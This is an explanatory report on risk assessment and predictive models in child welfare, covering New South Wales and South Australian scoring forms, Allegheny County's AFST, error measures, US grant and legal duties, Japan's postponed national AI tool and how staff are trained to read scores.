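# Oversight of automated decision tools in child welfare: training staff, auditing use and withdrawing tools that fail

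## Child welfare decisions and the tools that advise on them

Child welfare agencies are public bodies that receive reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, investigate some of them and, in the most serious cases, take a child into state care. Australians usually call this work child protection. Staff must decide quickly with partial information, and agencies have long looked for ways to make their judgement more consistent. They started adopting formal risk assessment in the 1990s, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, and most of the tools in use are still questionnaires that a caseworker fills in. In 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its hotline staff a score that a statistical model computes from government records.

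A hotline worker, caseworker, supervisor or judge makes the decision and can reject the advice of either kind of tool. But an agency that applies the same rule to every family repeats any mistake in it, and a caseworker who sees one family at a time is unlikely to notice. So somebody has to test the tool before staff rely on it, teach them what it can and cannot do, check how they use it, count its errors and be ready to switch it off.

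### One report, from the hotline to the court

In an invented case from New South Wales, Australia, a mother is raising four children alone, the youngest eighteen months old. A neighbour rings the state's child protection Helpline to say that the children were by themselves all evening. Helpline staff have already passed on three earlier reports about the family for investigation, two of them about neglect. The mother had treatment years ago for depression and a drinking problem, and she has been sober for five years.

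The Audit Office of New South Wales, in *Safeguarding the rights of Aboriginal children in the child protection system* (2024), described the stages such a call would go through. The department had a separate assessment tool for almost every stage. The state bought these tools in 2011, and they belong to a family called Structured Decision Making (SDM), supplied by the US non-profit Evident Change.

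First, the Helpline worker uses an SDM screening tool to judge whether the neighbour's information meets the legal threshold of "suspected risk of significant harm". In this step, called screening, staff "screen in" reports that call for investigation and "screen out" the rest. A screened-in report also gets a deadline of 24 hours, three days or ten days.

The report then goes to a local office, which decides whether it has a caseworker to send. The NSW Ombudsman's *No capacity to allocate*, published in February 2026, found that the department closes more than two thirds of risk-of-significant-harm reports in any year because it lacks capacity. For most families who reach this stage, the case is therefore closed for lack of staff before anyone starts another assessment.

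If a caseworker visits, she completes a safety assessment to judge whether a child is in immediate danger of serious harm and, if so, whether anything short of taking the child from the family into state care (removal) would deal with it. There are three possible results. "Safe" normally ends the department's intervention. "Safe with a plan" leaves the child at home under conditions worked out with the family. "Unsafe" means that the caseworker sees no way to protect the child at home, and she must then decide whether the danger is serious and immediate enough to justify removal.

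Within 30 days of the safety assessment, the caseworker completes a risk assessment, which considers future harm. Until September 2024 this was a points-based form that rated the family's risk as low, medium, high or very high, and a casework manager had to approve it. A low or medium rating meant closing the case. A high or very high rating supported a finding that the child needed care and protection, the threshold for the department to intervene, though the rating alone did not settle the legal question. Because the safety assessment comes first, a caseworker could remove a child before anyone had scored the family's risk.

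A removal also involves a judge. The department's practice mandate *Removal or assumption of a child* refers staff to the Children's Court's requirements, which are meant to ensure that the removal is lawful and in the child's interests.

Allegheny County uses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) at only one point on this path, to produce a score while hotline staff are deciding whether to investigate. Investigators and later caseworkers do not see the score, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The tool covers only "general protective service" reports, which Pennsylvania law lets the county dismiss without investigation. Even so, hotline staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day.

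### Points-based tools

Researchers build a points-based tool, also called an actuarial tool, from old case files. They look for family characteristics that tended to go along with later abuse or neglect, and turn the useful ones into questions worth about a point each. A caseworker answers the questions for a new family and adds up the points. The questions usually fall into two scales, one for future neglect and one for future abuse, as the Australian Institute of Family Studies' *Risk assessment approaches in child protection* describes.

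The old New South Wales form gave a family one point for having four or more children, counting an unborn child, another for having a child under two, and another if a parent had suffered abuse or neglect in childhood. A parent's mental illness, alcohol abuse and drug use added one point each, whether past or present, so recovery did not remove the point. Three or more earlier screened-in reports added three points. A family was rated high risk at 8 points on the abuse scale or 9 on the neglect scale.

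The invented family scores seven points from this list: one for the four children, one for the toddler, three for the earlier reports, one for the depression and one for the drinking. The Audit Office of New South Wales listed the points without saying which scale each one counts toward, so the total cannot be compared directly with the 8 or the 9. If every item counted toward abuse, the mother would be one point short of high risk before the caseworker scored anything about the evening in question. More likely, the points are split between the scales, and other items on the form would add to them.

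A complete form from neighbouring South Australia shows how the split works. The South Australia Department for Child Protection's *Initial Risk Assessment for Abuse and Neglect Policy and Procedures Manual* (2021) has 17 scored items, each with a neglect column and an abuse column. Some answers subtract a point, such as having only one child. The same family comes out like this:

| Item | The family | Neglect | Abuse |
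|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier screened-in reports alleging neglect | Two | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier screened-in reports of any kind | Three | 0 | 1 |
| Type of current report | Neglect | 1 | 0 |
| Children in the household | Four | 1 | 1 |
| Caregivers | One | 1 | 0 |
| Drug or alcohol problem, past or current | Past | 1 | 1 |
| Mental health concern, past or current | Past | 0 | 1 |
| Ten remaining items | No points | 0 | 0 |
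| **Total** | | **5** | **4** |

On either scale, a score up to 1 is low risk, 2 to 4 is moderate, and 5 or more is high. The higher result sets the level for the whole family, so this family is at high risk and the recommendation is to keep the case open for services. Without the drinking problem, which the mother dealt with five years ago, the neglect score would be 4, the family would be at moderate risk, and the recommendation would be to close the case unless a safety problem remained.

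Two of the five neglect points exist only because people reported her. Under the manual's rules, the current report counts even if the investigator finds no neglect, and earlier screened-in reports count even if nobody looked into them. A family that attracts more reports therefore scores higher, whatever happens inside the home. The Audit Office of New South Wales raised this objection on behalf of Aboriginal families, who face heavier surveillance and over-reporting. The statistical defence is that each item was included because it was associated with later abuse or neglect in past cases. An item can still be unfair to the person it describes even if it predicts well, and how well it predicts in a particular place and year needs to be tested.

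Staff can depart from the result, which is called an override. On the South Australian form four conditions push the final level to high regardless of points:

- sexual abuse where the perpetrator may still have access to the child
- a non-accidental injury to a child under three
- a severe non-accidental injury at any age
- a child's death, now or earlier, through a caregiver's action or inaction

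Otherwise a worker can raise the level by one step if she gives a reason and a supervisor approves. New South Wales had the same rule. Neither rule lets a worker lower the level, but a South Australian worker who thinks the score is too high can still close the case against the recommendation if she records why.

New South Wales stopped scoring families in this way on 12 September 2024, according to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *Changes to assessing risk in child protection* (2024). The state kept the SDM safety assessment but replaced the form with a Family Based Assessment, which has 13 unweighted questions and leaves the conclusion to the caseworker's professional judgement.

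### Predictive risk models

A predictive risk model draws on records that the government already holds, so no one has to fill in a form. Suppose the same mother lived in Pittsburgh. The call screener takes down the neighbour's report and checks the names against the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from many public services. The screener then adds anyone missing from the household and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which produces a score from 1 to 20.

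Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, documented how they built the second version. It used records from child welfare, the jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health services and births. The developers began with 82,211 entries, one for each child on each report made between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 entries where the county had gone on to investigate, and attached 451 facts to each one. Then they fitted a LASSO regression, a method that penalises large weights, so that facts which add little to the prediction end up with a weight of zero. That left 126 facts. In outline, the model computes

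risk = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂₆x₁₂₆

where each x is a fact from the records, each b is its weight and b₀ is a constant. The weights are the ones that best separated children whom a court ordered out of the home within two years from children who stayed.

The developers then ranked the results and divided them into twenty bands, each holding five percent of the entries. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted likelihood of removal is in the top five percent, but the score does not directly show how likely removal is.

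A report gets the score of its highest-scoring child. If the four children in the invented family scored 9, 11, 14 and 18, the report would score 18. Larger families are therefore more likely to get a high score, which probably explains why 24 percent of reports in 2019 met the county's definition of high risk when the three top bands held 15 percent of child entries.

Under the rules that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services described in 2024, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 is in the home. The default decision is then to screen in. When the score is 1 to 12 and every child is aged seven or older, the screener sees a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is to screen out. In all other cases, the screener sees the score and gets no recommendation. Supervisors can override either default, and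 regularly do.

The developers trained the model only on reports that the county had investigated, but screeners use the score on all general protective service reports, including the kinds that earlier screeners screened out. This makes it harder to establish whether the model's weights work equally well for the families in those reports.

The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, had a second model alongside the one that predicted removal. It predicted whether somebody would report a screened-out child again within two years, and the screener saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues gave several reasons for dropping it. A family can attract repeated calls because the parents are fighting over custody, which is weak evidence of abuse. Reporting is also the stage at which Black children are most over-represented, so a model of future reports tends to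 over-represent them too. Screeners found that its high scores often did not fit the cases they thought worth investigating. When the developers compared scores with hospital records of children's injuries, the re-referral model added nothing to the removal model.

### What the tools predict, and how to count their errors

The problem with re-referral was an extreme case of one that all these tools share. Agencies have records of what people reported, what investigators concluded and what courts ordered, but no record of how many children suffered abuse or neglect. Developers therefore train each tool on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for maltreatment itself.

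The tools use different proxies. The AFST predicts court-ordered removal, while the old New South Wales form predicted another face-to-face assessment by a caseworker within 18 months. The state's data dictionary, Metadata.NSW, therefore defines the form's result as an estimate of "future child welfare system involvement". Allegheny County's public web page on the AFST, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm, which is a larger claim than the tool's training supports.

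Vaithianathan and colleagues accepted that a model of this kind might be predicting how institutions behave, so they looked for evidence from outside the agency. They linked the scores to records from the children's hospital that most local families use. The odds of a hospital visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk report as after other reports, and 1.46 times as high for injuries classed as abusive. The link was weaker for Black children. This is decent evidence that the score tracks something real about children's lives, but it does not show how much the score reflects harm rather than the habits of caseworkers and courts.

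Choosing a proxy makes it possible to count mistakes. Suppose an agency receives reports about 100 children, and courts later remove 10 of them. The agency's tool had rated 24 of the 100 as high risk, and courts removed 6 of those 24.

The false positive rate is the share of children without the predicted outcome whom the tool rated high risk. The tool rated 18 of the 90 children who stayed home high risk, so the rate is 20 percent. The false negative rate is the share of children with the predicted outcome whom the tool did not rate high risk. It missed 4 of the 10 children with that outcome, so the rate is 40 percent.

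The false positive rate is the share of high ratings among children who stayed home, though people often read it as the chance that a high rating is wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 20 percent, but 18 of the 24 high ratings, or 75 percent, went to children who stayed home. The second figure is much larger because removal is uncommon. A 20 percent error rate among the ninety children who stayed home produces 18 wrong ratings, compared with six correct high ratings among the ten who were removed.

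An agency can trade one type of error for the other by moving the cut-off. If it lowers the cut-off so that the tool flags 8 of the 10 removed children and 36 of the 90 others, the false negative rate halves to 20 percent and the false positive rate doubles to 40 percent. Which setting is better depends on how the agency weighs missing a child against investigating a family needlessly, a judgment no calculation can settle.

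Developers often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in removal had a higher score than a randomly chosen case that did not. Random scoring would give an AUC of 50 percent, and the second version of the AFST reached about 76 percent. Since the AUC does not use a cut-off, an agency cannot work out either error rate from it.

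All of these figures are limited by their use of court removal as a proxy for harm. If a parent beats a child but no court ever removes the child, a low score counts as correct. A high score for the same child counts as a false positive if it leads to help that keeps the family together.

### Who uses these tools in late 2026

Points-based tools are much more common. About two thirds of US states use a version of the SDM risk assessment, according to a 2024 count by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, and most of the others have their own structured checklists. NC DHHS's *SDM Risk Assessment Policy & Procedures Manual* (2025) sets out North Carolina's current version. Queensland, Australia, also uses SDM.

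Predictive risk models remain rare. Allegheny County still uses the AFST, according to the county's own page. The AFST was never a state tool, so headlines saying that Pennsylvania dropped it are wrong. Los Angeles County and the Colorado counties of Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas were also using such models in 2024, and StateScoop also lists New York City. When the federal Administration for Children and Families invited agencies to discuss these models in late 2025, 21 came, and only four represented states where any county used one.

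Some newer projects go beyond screening hotline calls. In Northampton County, Pennsylvania, researchers ran a randomised trial of a model that directs supervisors' attention to particular families with open cases. Idaho planned to start a pilot in January 2026 and expand it statewide that March. The planned system has one module that scores incoming reports, another that shows supervisors the scores and histories of open cases, and a third that maps family relationships.

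The largest expansion so far came in August 2026, when the Administration for Children and Families awarded $6 million for pilots in ten jurisdictions. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation. Each gets roughly $600,000, with conditions on governance and evaluation, for a three-year project due to begin on 30 September. Only some will score hotline calls; others will test models for choosing foster placements, finding children a permanent home or reducing caseworkers' paperwork, where a wrong prediction causes a different kind of harm. The federal government already pays half of certain costs for any state that wants to build such a model, so states that weren't selected don't have to wait for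 another round.

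## Legal duties, contracts and tests before a tool is used

The US government wants more agencies to try predictive risk models, and it leaves most decisions about testing and controlling them to the agencies. Before releasing a tool, an agency has to settle the tool's purpose, which records it may lawfully use and what the supplier must hand over, and test how well it performs on past cases. Someone must also have the authority to refuse release. Japan's government had nearly finished a national tool when it postponed release because of a trial on 100 old cases. Kishimoto and Kudo (岸本 and 工藤, 2025) reconstruct these events from official papers and press reports in *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく*.

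### US federal guidance and grant conditions

The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which is paying for the ten new pilots, makes the federal case for these models in its issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). ACF published the brief on 5 March 2026, after a roundtable in December 2025. The press release announcing the grant money (ACF, 2026) gives dates a year too early for the brief and the roundtable.

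In the brief, ACF argued that the manual forms most agencies use are slow, prone to human error and poor at prediction, and that predictive risk models are more accurate and more consistent. On results, it wrote only that trials and other studies suggest the tools could make children safer, save staff time and reduce disparities. According to FREOPP, a think tank that favours these models, ACF also wrote that professionals should keep the final decision, and it acknowledged concerns about bias and transparency. The brief is not binding, so a state that disagrees can keep using its manual forms.

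The Children's Bureau, an office within ACF, has since issued guidance on predictive analytics in Comprehensive Child Welfare Information Systems, the case-management systems that states build partly with federal money. Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes this guidance as encouragement to consider responsible uses of the technology, and adds that states may be able to include the cost in their system budgets. Mathematica is a research and consulting firm that helps agencies with such projects, so it has an interest in seeing them go ahead.

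A separate memo, the Children's Bureau's *Clarifying Duplication in Modular Modernization, Replacement, and Data Readiness Efforts* (2026), matters for testing, although it creates no new requirements. The Bureau does not want to pay for two automated functions that do the same job for the same users unless the state plans to merge them or retire one. A state replacing an old function has to document the old function's problems, how the new one improves on it, and any governance or risk management considerations.

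Running a new model alongside the existing risk form for a while is one of the safest ways to find out whether the model is better. This could look like duplicated work, but the Bureau accepts a time-limited period of parallel running if the state explains it, so an agency should write the comparison into its funding documents from the start.

The grants carry firmer terms. StateScoop reported that ACF received 21 applications for the ten awards. Applicants had to respond to the Children's Bureau's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), which required every project to include a way of monitoring its model over time. The Bureau asked for plans on the main controls and left their content largely to the applicant:

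| Subject | What applicants had to describe | What they could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | How they will keep checking the model, with data from everyday operations | Which measures to use and how often |
| Recalibration | How they will re-examine the weights of the model's variables | When to do it and what should prompt it |
| Thresholds | How they will set risk thresholds and check that these suit local conditions | Where to put the cut-off and which errors to tolerate |
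| Overrides | What opportunities staff will have for "clinical overrides" | Who may override a score, and in which direction |
| Training | Their training arrangements and how they will support staff who use the model | What to teach and whether to test it |
| Community engagement | How families and community groups will take part in design and oversight | Whom to invite and how much power to give them |

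An applicant could therefore satisfy the Bureau by promising to recalibrate, without giving a date. The scoring did little to correct this. Reviewers could award up to 120 points, including 40 for the team's experience and expertise. Recalibration and thresholds together made up one of twelve items sharing 25 points. The evaluation plan was worth 10 points, the same as the bonus for joining A Home for Every Child, ACF's campaign to match the number of foster homes to the number of children who need one.

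After the award, Bureau staff still review and approve the planning stages before a grantee starts implementation, so they could send back a weak test plan. Applicants had to explain how they would keep the useful parts of the project going once the federal money ran out, but the application instructions contain no request for stop criteria, the conditions under which an agency would switch the model off.

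One spending rule could affect how grantees check for racial bias. It bars them from using the money for diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities, including "DEI- or DEIA-related research", as far as the law and court orders allow. The ban might cover audits of racial error, such as a comparison of false positive rates for Black and white children, but neither the funding rules nor ACF's announcement of the money establishes that it does.

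Some of the Bureau's other terms suggest that it does not. Reviewers gave credit for expertise in "ethical and equity considerations", and applicants had to describe their experience mitigating bias. ACF also counts reduced disparities as a possible benefit of these models, and nobody can confirm that benefit without comparing groups. A grantee planning such an audit would still do well to get a written answer from the Bureau first, or to pay for the audit with other money.

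### Laws that bind an agency

Grant terms bind only the agencies that take the grants, but disability law applies much more widely because US child welfare agencies depend on federal funds for their ordinary work. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids disability discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a new rule under it in 2024. The Children's Bureau notified state and tribal agencies of the rule in its *Information Memoranda*. The rule prohibits child welfare decisions based on stereotypes or generalisations about a parent's disability and calls for individual assessment based on objective evidence.

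That complicates the use of any tool whose score rises because a parent has had a mental illness. The South Australian form has such an item, and the developers of Allegheny's AFST used behavioural health records. A US agency using such an item should expect to show both that the item predicts the outcome and that a worker looked at how this particular parent copes. The statistical link alone may not be enough, because it generalises from other parents.

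Colorado and New York each passed a law on automated decisions in 2024. Colorado's AI Act originally required organisations using high-risk systems to carry out impact assessments and notify the people affected. The legislature has since amended it, so an agency has to check the current text and the date each duty starts. New York's law concerns state agencies. In both states, counties run child welfare under state supervision, so a county that wants to use a model needs legal advice on whether these duties fall on the county, the state or neither.

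The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a public body to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect, what harm could follow, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers eligibility for essential public benefits and services but does not name child protection, so it is unclear whether the list includes a score that guides investigations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so the start date also needs checking.

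An agency not covered by these laws could still use the European questions, since answering them requires no particular technology. An agency is not ready to test a tool until it can say whom the tool will affect.

### Purpose and data

Agencies should start with the decision they want to improve, according to Mathematica, but they often start by asking what model they can build. The decision affects what information the model can use and what harm its mistakes can do. A hotline model has to work within minutes from existing records and whatever the caller knows, and its mistakes can send an investigator to a family for no reason. A model that picks out open cases for a supervisor can also use what the investigator has found. Its false alarms mostly waste the supervisor's time, but a low score could lead the supervisor to stop looking at a child who is in danger.

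Not every grantee has said publicly which decision its model will inform. In *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026), the Indiana Department of Child Services promised quicker and better informed decisions and listed the same five activities as ACF's press release, in almost the same words, but did not name the decision. Staff, families and outside reviewers cannot judge whether a model is accurate enough until they know what someone will do with its score.

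A model can also be useful without advising on any single family. In Arizona, Mathematica used predictive modelling to help the child safety department's leaders compare ways of responding to reports. The state then directed prevention and treatment towards newborns exposed to drugs or alcohol and families experiencing domestic violence. A faulty model could have misdirected a budget there, but it would not have given a hotline worker a score to use in deciding about a particular child.

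The agency also needs enough staff to act on the results. In New South Wales, where most serious reports close for lack of staff, a better ranking could change which families get a visit without increasing the number of visits. Mathematica recommends using a pilot to find out, among other things, whether supervisors have time to respond to a model's output.

The agency also needs a written legal basis for each source of records, and that basis has to cover using the records in the tool. A law that lets a clinic tell a caseworker about one parent's treatment during an investigation does not necessarily let the agency put every parent's treatment history into a model. Agencies have found this legal basis hard to arrange. In interviews with ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, they said that federal templates for data-sharing agreements and common definitions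 for data would help.

Keeping old reports is disputed. FREOPP noted that many states delete past reports or restrict access to them, and it wants states to keep even screened-out reports for internal analysis. More history might improve a model's predictions, but it would also prolong the effect of unproven accusations, which already raise a family's score on forms such as South Australia's. Lawmakers who ordered deletion considered the family's interest as well as the agency's, and a project team buying software should not reverse their decision.

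### What to put in the contract

Many agencies will buy a tool or hire someone to build it. *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, a guide by Teixeira, Jacobs-Smith and Boyas published by the non-profit MITRE, offers principles for agency staff who have to write the contract. Agencies told ASPE that federal help with vendor contracts, among other things, would be useful.

The 2026 grants required signed agreements with every outside partner, covering roles, resources, work schedules and estimated pay. Applicants also had to explain how they and their contractors would protect confidential information, and what would happen to it when the project ended. An agency could meet all these requirements without being able to examine the model it had paid for.

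Audit access is the contract term agencies will miss most if they leave it out. The agency, and any outside auditor it chooses, should be able to see the model's weights, the score for each case and a log of who opened that score. People tend to blame the tool after a tragedy, and logs can show whether staff checked its result. After a four-year-old girl died in Mie Prefecture, Japan, in 2023, login records helped investigators establish that her caseworker and the caseworker's superiors had not checked the AI result on the day in 2022 when they decided against removing her.

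Documentation should be good enough for another statistician to rebuild the model. The AFST's developers published their record counts and methods, and a contract can require the same of any supplier. The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model. Otherwise an auditor who finds a high error rate in one year's cases may not be able to tell which version produced it.

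Exit terms are easy to neglect at the start, but a supplier has little reason to agree to them after signing. New South Wales kept its points-based risk form for thirteen years, long enough for an agency to build its training, paperwork and computer systems around a product. The contract should let the agency keep past scores in a readable form, because a court or a family may ask about a score long afterwards. It should also require the supplier to help with the changeover and to delete its own copies of families' records.

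### How Japan stopped its national tool

Japan's child guidance centres, the local offices that handle abuse cases, can take a child out of the home for up to two months in principle, a measure called temporary protection. In the 2022 fiscal year the centres dealt with 214,843 abuse cases and used temporary protection for abuse 29,860 times. They were chronically short of staff, and the Children and Families Agency, the national body for child policy, hoped an AI tool would help them decide.

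According to Kishimoto and Kudo, the developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of past abuse. For each new case, a worker would answer 91 questions, including whether the child had injuries, where they were and how the parents behaved. The tool would then display scores from 0 to 100, including one for the need for temporary protection and one for the risk of further abuse. Spending began in the 2021 fiscal year and reached about 1 billion yen, which appears to cover specifications, design, prototypes and evaluation. By March 2024 the prototype was almost complete.

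During the following year, centres in ten local government areas tried it on 100 real cases from the past. Senior managers at each centre looked at the temporary protection score and gave their opinion:

| Managers' view of the score | Cases |
|---|---|
| Too high | 13 |
| Too low | 41 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 |
| No such objection | 38 |

Managers disputed 62 percent of the scores, which a national newspaper reported as a 60 percent error rate. But the managers were comparing the tool with their own judgement, and they may have been wrong about some of the children. A hundred cases is a small sample, though if it was a fair one, the true share of disputed scores is probably between 52 and 71 percent.

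Managers thought the score too low about three times as often as too high, and this imbalance is harder to dismiss than the disagreement itself. Some serious cases also received very low scores. If the managers were broadly right, a worker who trusted the tool would have left children in danger at home.

Part of the problem was that the form let workers record only whether something was present, so a small bruise and a severe injury could produce the same answer. According to officials quoted in the press, the developers had also left out important signs such as a child's weight loss. Yet staff already thought there were too many questions. The outside experts who advised the Children and Families Agency concluded that a fixed list of yes-or-no answers gave too little information for a risk score, and that adding more questions would be too much work for staff. A model like the AFST avoids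 this problem by using existing databases, but it is limited to the information they contain.

The training records were another weakness. Experts quoted in the press thought 5,000 records were too few, and the AFST's developers had about nine times as many. The quality of the records may have mattered as much as their number. In a survey of child guidance centres in December 2020, nearly all used a risk assessment sheet, but when and how they filled it in varied. Only about one in ten of the centres using the sheet took steps to keep staff ratings consistent. More than nine in ten of those that replied did not analyse their own operational data. AiCAN, the company that ran the survey, sells a competing tool, but the findings do not make the market for such tools look promising. Kishimoto and Kudo question whether the government should have prioritised AI over this groundwork.

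The Children and Families Agency commissioned a study and convened a review that included outside experts. It concluded that staff were unlikely to use the tool, that it was not accurate enough on its own and that it might lead them to make wrong decisions. Since children's lives could depend on those decisions, the agency postponed the release. It reported this in a committee paper in late December 2024, but the wider public learned of it only in March 2025.

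The agency is still pursuing AI. It wants a later version to learn from written descriptions instead of tick-boxes, and it has budgeted for software that transcribes and summarises interviews and phone calls.

The trial was useful because managers found the problem while no child's case depended on the tool. But by then the prototype was nearly finished and much of the money had been spent. The agency could have tested the central idea far earlier, without any software, by reducing 100 old case files to the 91 answers and asking experienced managers whether they could decide from those alone. If the managers had said that the answers left out information they needed, there would have been little reason to expect a model to do better with the same answers.

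### Designing a better trial on past cases

A trial like Japan's can be cheap and fast, and a few changes would make its results easier to interpret. The agency should use cases that were not used to train the model, preferably later ones, because a model tends to appear more accurate on its training records. Managers should see each file as it stood on the day of the original decision and write down their own view before they see the score, since the score may sway their judgement towards it.

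The agency can then compare the manager's and the model's assessments with what happened next. Records of later injuries or new confirmed abuse are imperfect, but they can help the agency judge which was right when the two disagree.

Mathematica also recommends checking at this stage whether the model is well calibrated, whether its performance holds steady over time, whether it performs differently across groups of families and whether staff find it usable. If a model is well calibrated, courts will later remove about 10 percent of the children it gives a 10 percent chance of removal. Mathematica says agencies should not use a model for high-stakes decisions if it fails to separate higher from lower risk, is badly calibrated, works unevenly across groups or drifts over time.

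The agency should set a pass mark for these checks before anyone sees the results. In an English project from 2020, the research organisation What Works for Children's Social Care built models with four local authorities to predict which children's cases would become more serious. It had set a threshold for success beforehand, and none of the models reached it. On average, they missed about four in five of the children at risk. Without that threshold, a project team could have called the best of the models promising and moved on to a pilot.

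A model that passes tests on old files should next run on live reports, with its scores hidden from the staff making decisions, because old files cannot reproduce the conditions of a busy shift. The agency can then see whether records arrive in time, whether names match the right people and how many families the chosen threshold would flag each week. A pilot with visible scores makes sense only after this step, and is still likely to bring surprises. In Los Angeles County, where Mathematica helped monitor a pilot, staff feedback led to refinements of the tool and raised concerns about fairness and workflow.

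### Testing language models on case notes

Japan's plan to learn from written descriptions depends on whether software can interpret what caseworkers write. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) examined a related task at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that it was supervising some families longer than necessary, which is stressful for them and takes workers away from other families. It wanted to know whether language models could track a family's progress from caseworkers' notes.

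During a family's first month of ongoing services, the caseworker and the family agree on a service plan. It sets out long-term objectives, the activities that should lead to them, the reasons and a timetable. One plan aimed for the children to grow up with parents who handle conflict in a healthy way, and one activity was for a family member to learn to control his anger. Evidence of whether that is happening is scattered through the caseworker's later notes.

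The researchers first used BERTopic, a program that groups passages by subject, to find themes shared by the plans and the later notes. They then took a smaller set of notes and used Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to pick out those with information about the family's goals. They labelled the same notes by hand to check the model's answers. Finally, they used the model to identify which of the themes appeared in the notes. They ran the software locally because the records were too sensitive to send to an outside service.

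Moon and colleagues concluded that such tools could help workers notice progress or departures from the plan that they might otherwise overlook. However, the tools missed changes in a case that only someone with social work training and discretion would recognise. Practitioners most wanted help with those changes, so that they could step in before a concern grew.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models are much better at reading long and complicated text, so some of the failures may no longer occur. Even a better model cannot find information the worker never wrote down. An agency considering a current model should repeat the comparison against its own staff's labels. The labelled set should include many difficult cases, because a model could score well overall by finding routine mentions of appointments and classes while missing families whose situations are getting worse.

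### Who can refuse release

A failed test protects people only if someone can act on the result. Kishimoto and Kudo explain that this is hard in Japan because officials work under an assumption that government does not make mistakes. Stopping a project can damage the career of the person in charge, so weak programmes continue. They want agencies to set criteria in advance for continuing or stopping a project, and to record the reasons and lessons when one fails.

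If an American agency has already won a three-year grant, signed a supplier and announced the project in a press release, it has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous trial results favorably. The manager who applied for the grant is badly placed to judge those results impartially.

The agency should name one senior person outside the project team who must approve the tool in writing before staff can see its scores. That person should get the pass mark before the trial and the full results after it, including the cases where experienced staff disagreed with the tool. Outside advice can help, and Allegheny County commissioned an ethics review before it launched the AFST. But an adviser can usually only object, so the agency still needs an official who can stop the release.

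Officials also need to be able to reject a doubtful tool without wasting the budget. They can't if the contract requires full payment on delivery and the trial comes afterwards. Holding back a large part of the fee until the tool passes would make refusal easier.

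## Training staff to read and question a score

Staff who see an approved tool's scores have to decide how much weight to give them. An agency gains nothing from their judgement if they follow every score, and it wastes the money it spent on the model if they ignore them all. The best record of an agency trying to teach staff a middle course comes from Allegheny County, where evaluators surveyed hotline staff during the AFST's first year and other researchers watched staff at work about five years after launch.

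### The training at launch

Before August 2016, Allegheny's call screeners collected information and their supervisors decided whether to investigate. When the county introduced the AFST, screeners also had to rate risk and safety, run the score and recommend a decision, which a supervisor then approved or changed.

Allegheny County trained staff in how predictive risk modelling works, what the county wanted from it, and how to produce and interpret a score, according to *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation the county commissioned from Hornby Zeller Associates. Trainers went through the new procedure step by step and used case scenarios to show when to look for more records and how to apply the score.

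Sixteen of the 21 screeners answered a survey two months after launch, and 13 of them said the training had prepared them somewhat or very well. In a second survey some months later, 17 of 18 said they understood what the score predicted and all 18 felt adequately prepared to use the tool, but only half were confident that it could assess risk accurately.

The surveys recorded how prepared screeners felt but did not test what they knew, and the evaluators' interviews give some reason to doubt that screeners understood the score. One member of the county's quality and analytics staff said that people kept forgetting the score was not about the current allegation. Another said that in the tool, "risk" meant a later report or a placement in foster care, while staff were used to it meaning imminent serious harm. A screener with the second meaning in mind could sincerely report understanding the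 score while misunderstanding it.

### What staff worked out for themselves

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors at the same hotline. Most of the 13 knew very little about how the AFST worked, and one asked the visiting researcher to explain the score. Six described some training years earlier on how to run the tool and view the score, but few recalled being told which facts the model used. Five of the nine screeners had used the tool since they were hired, so some of them had probably missed the launch sessions.

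Staff experimented with the tool. They bet informally on what a family would score before running it. They left a relative off a report, ran the score, then put the relative back and ran it again. When a score surprised them, they talked it over, although the official procedure assigned only one screener and one supervisor to each report. One supervisor watched a score fall from 14 to 7 but could find no change in the inputs.

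Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the published description of the model:

| What staff believed | What the model did at the time |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely correct |
| More people on the report raise the score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children had a negative weight |
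| A history of treatment raises the score | Substance abuse raised it slightly, while neurotic disorders lowered it slightly |
| Receiving public benefits raises the score | Wrong since November 2018, when the model stopped using welfare records |
| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some staff) | Wrong since 2018, when the developers added broad allegation categories |

These are good guesses for people with so little information. Even the belief about children is understandable, because a report received the score of its highest-scoring child. The last two beliefs describe the first version of the AFST fairly well. The developers had since changed the model, but some staff still had the old one in mind.

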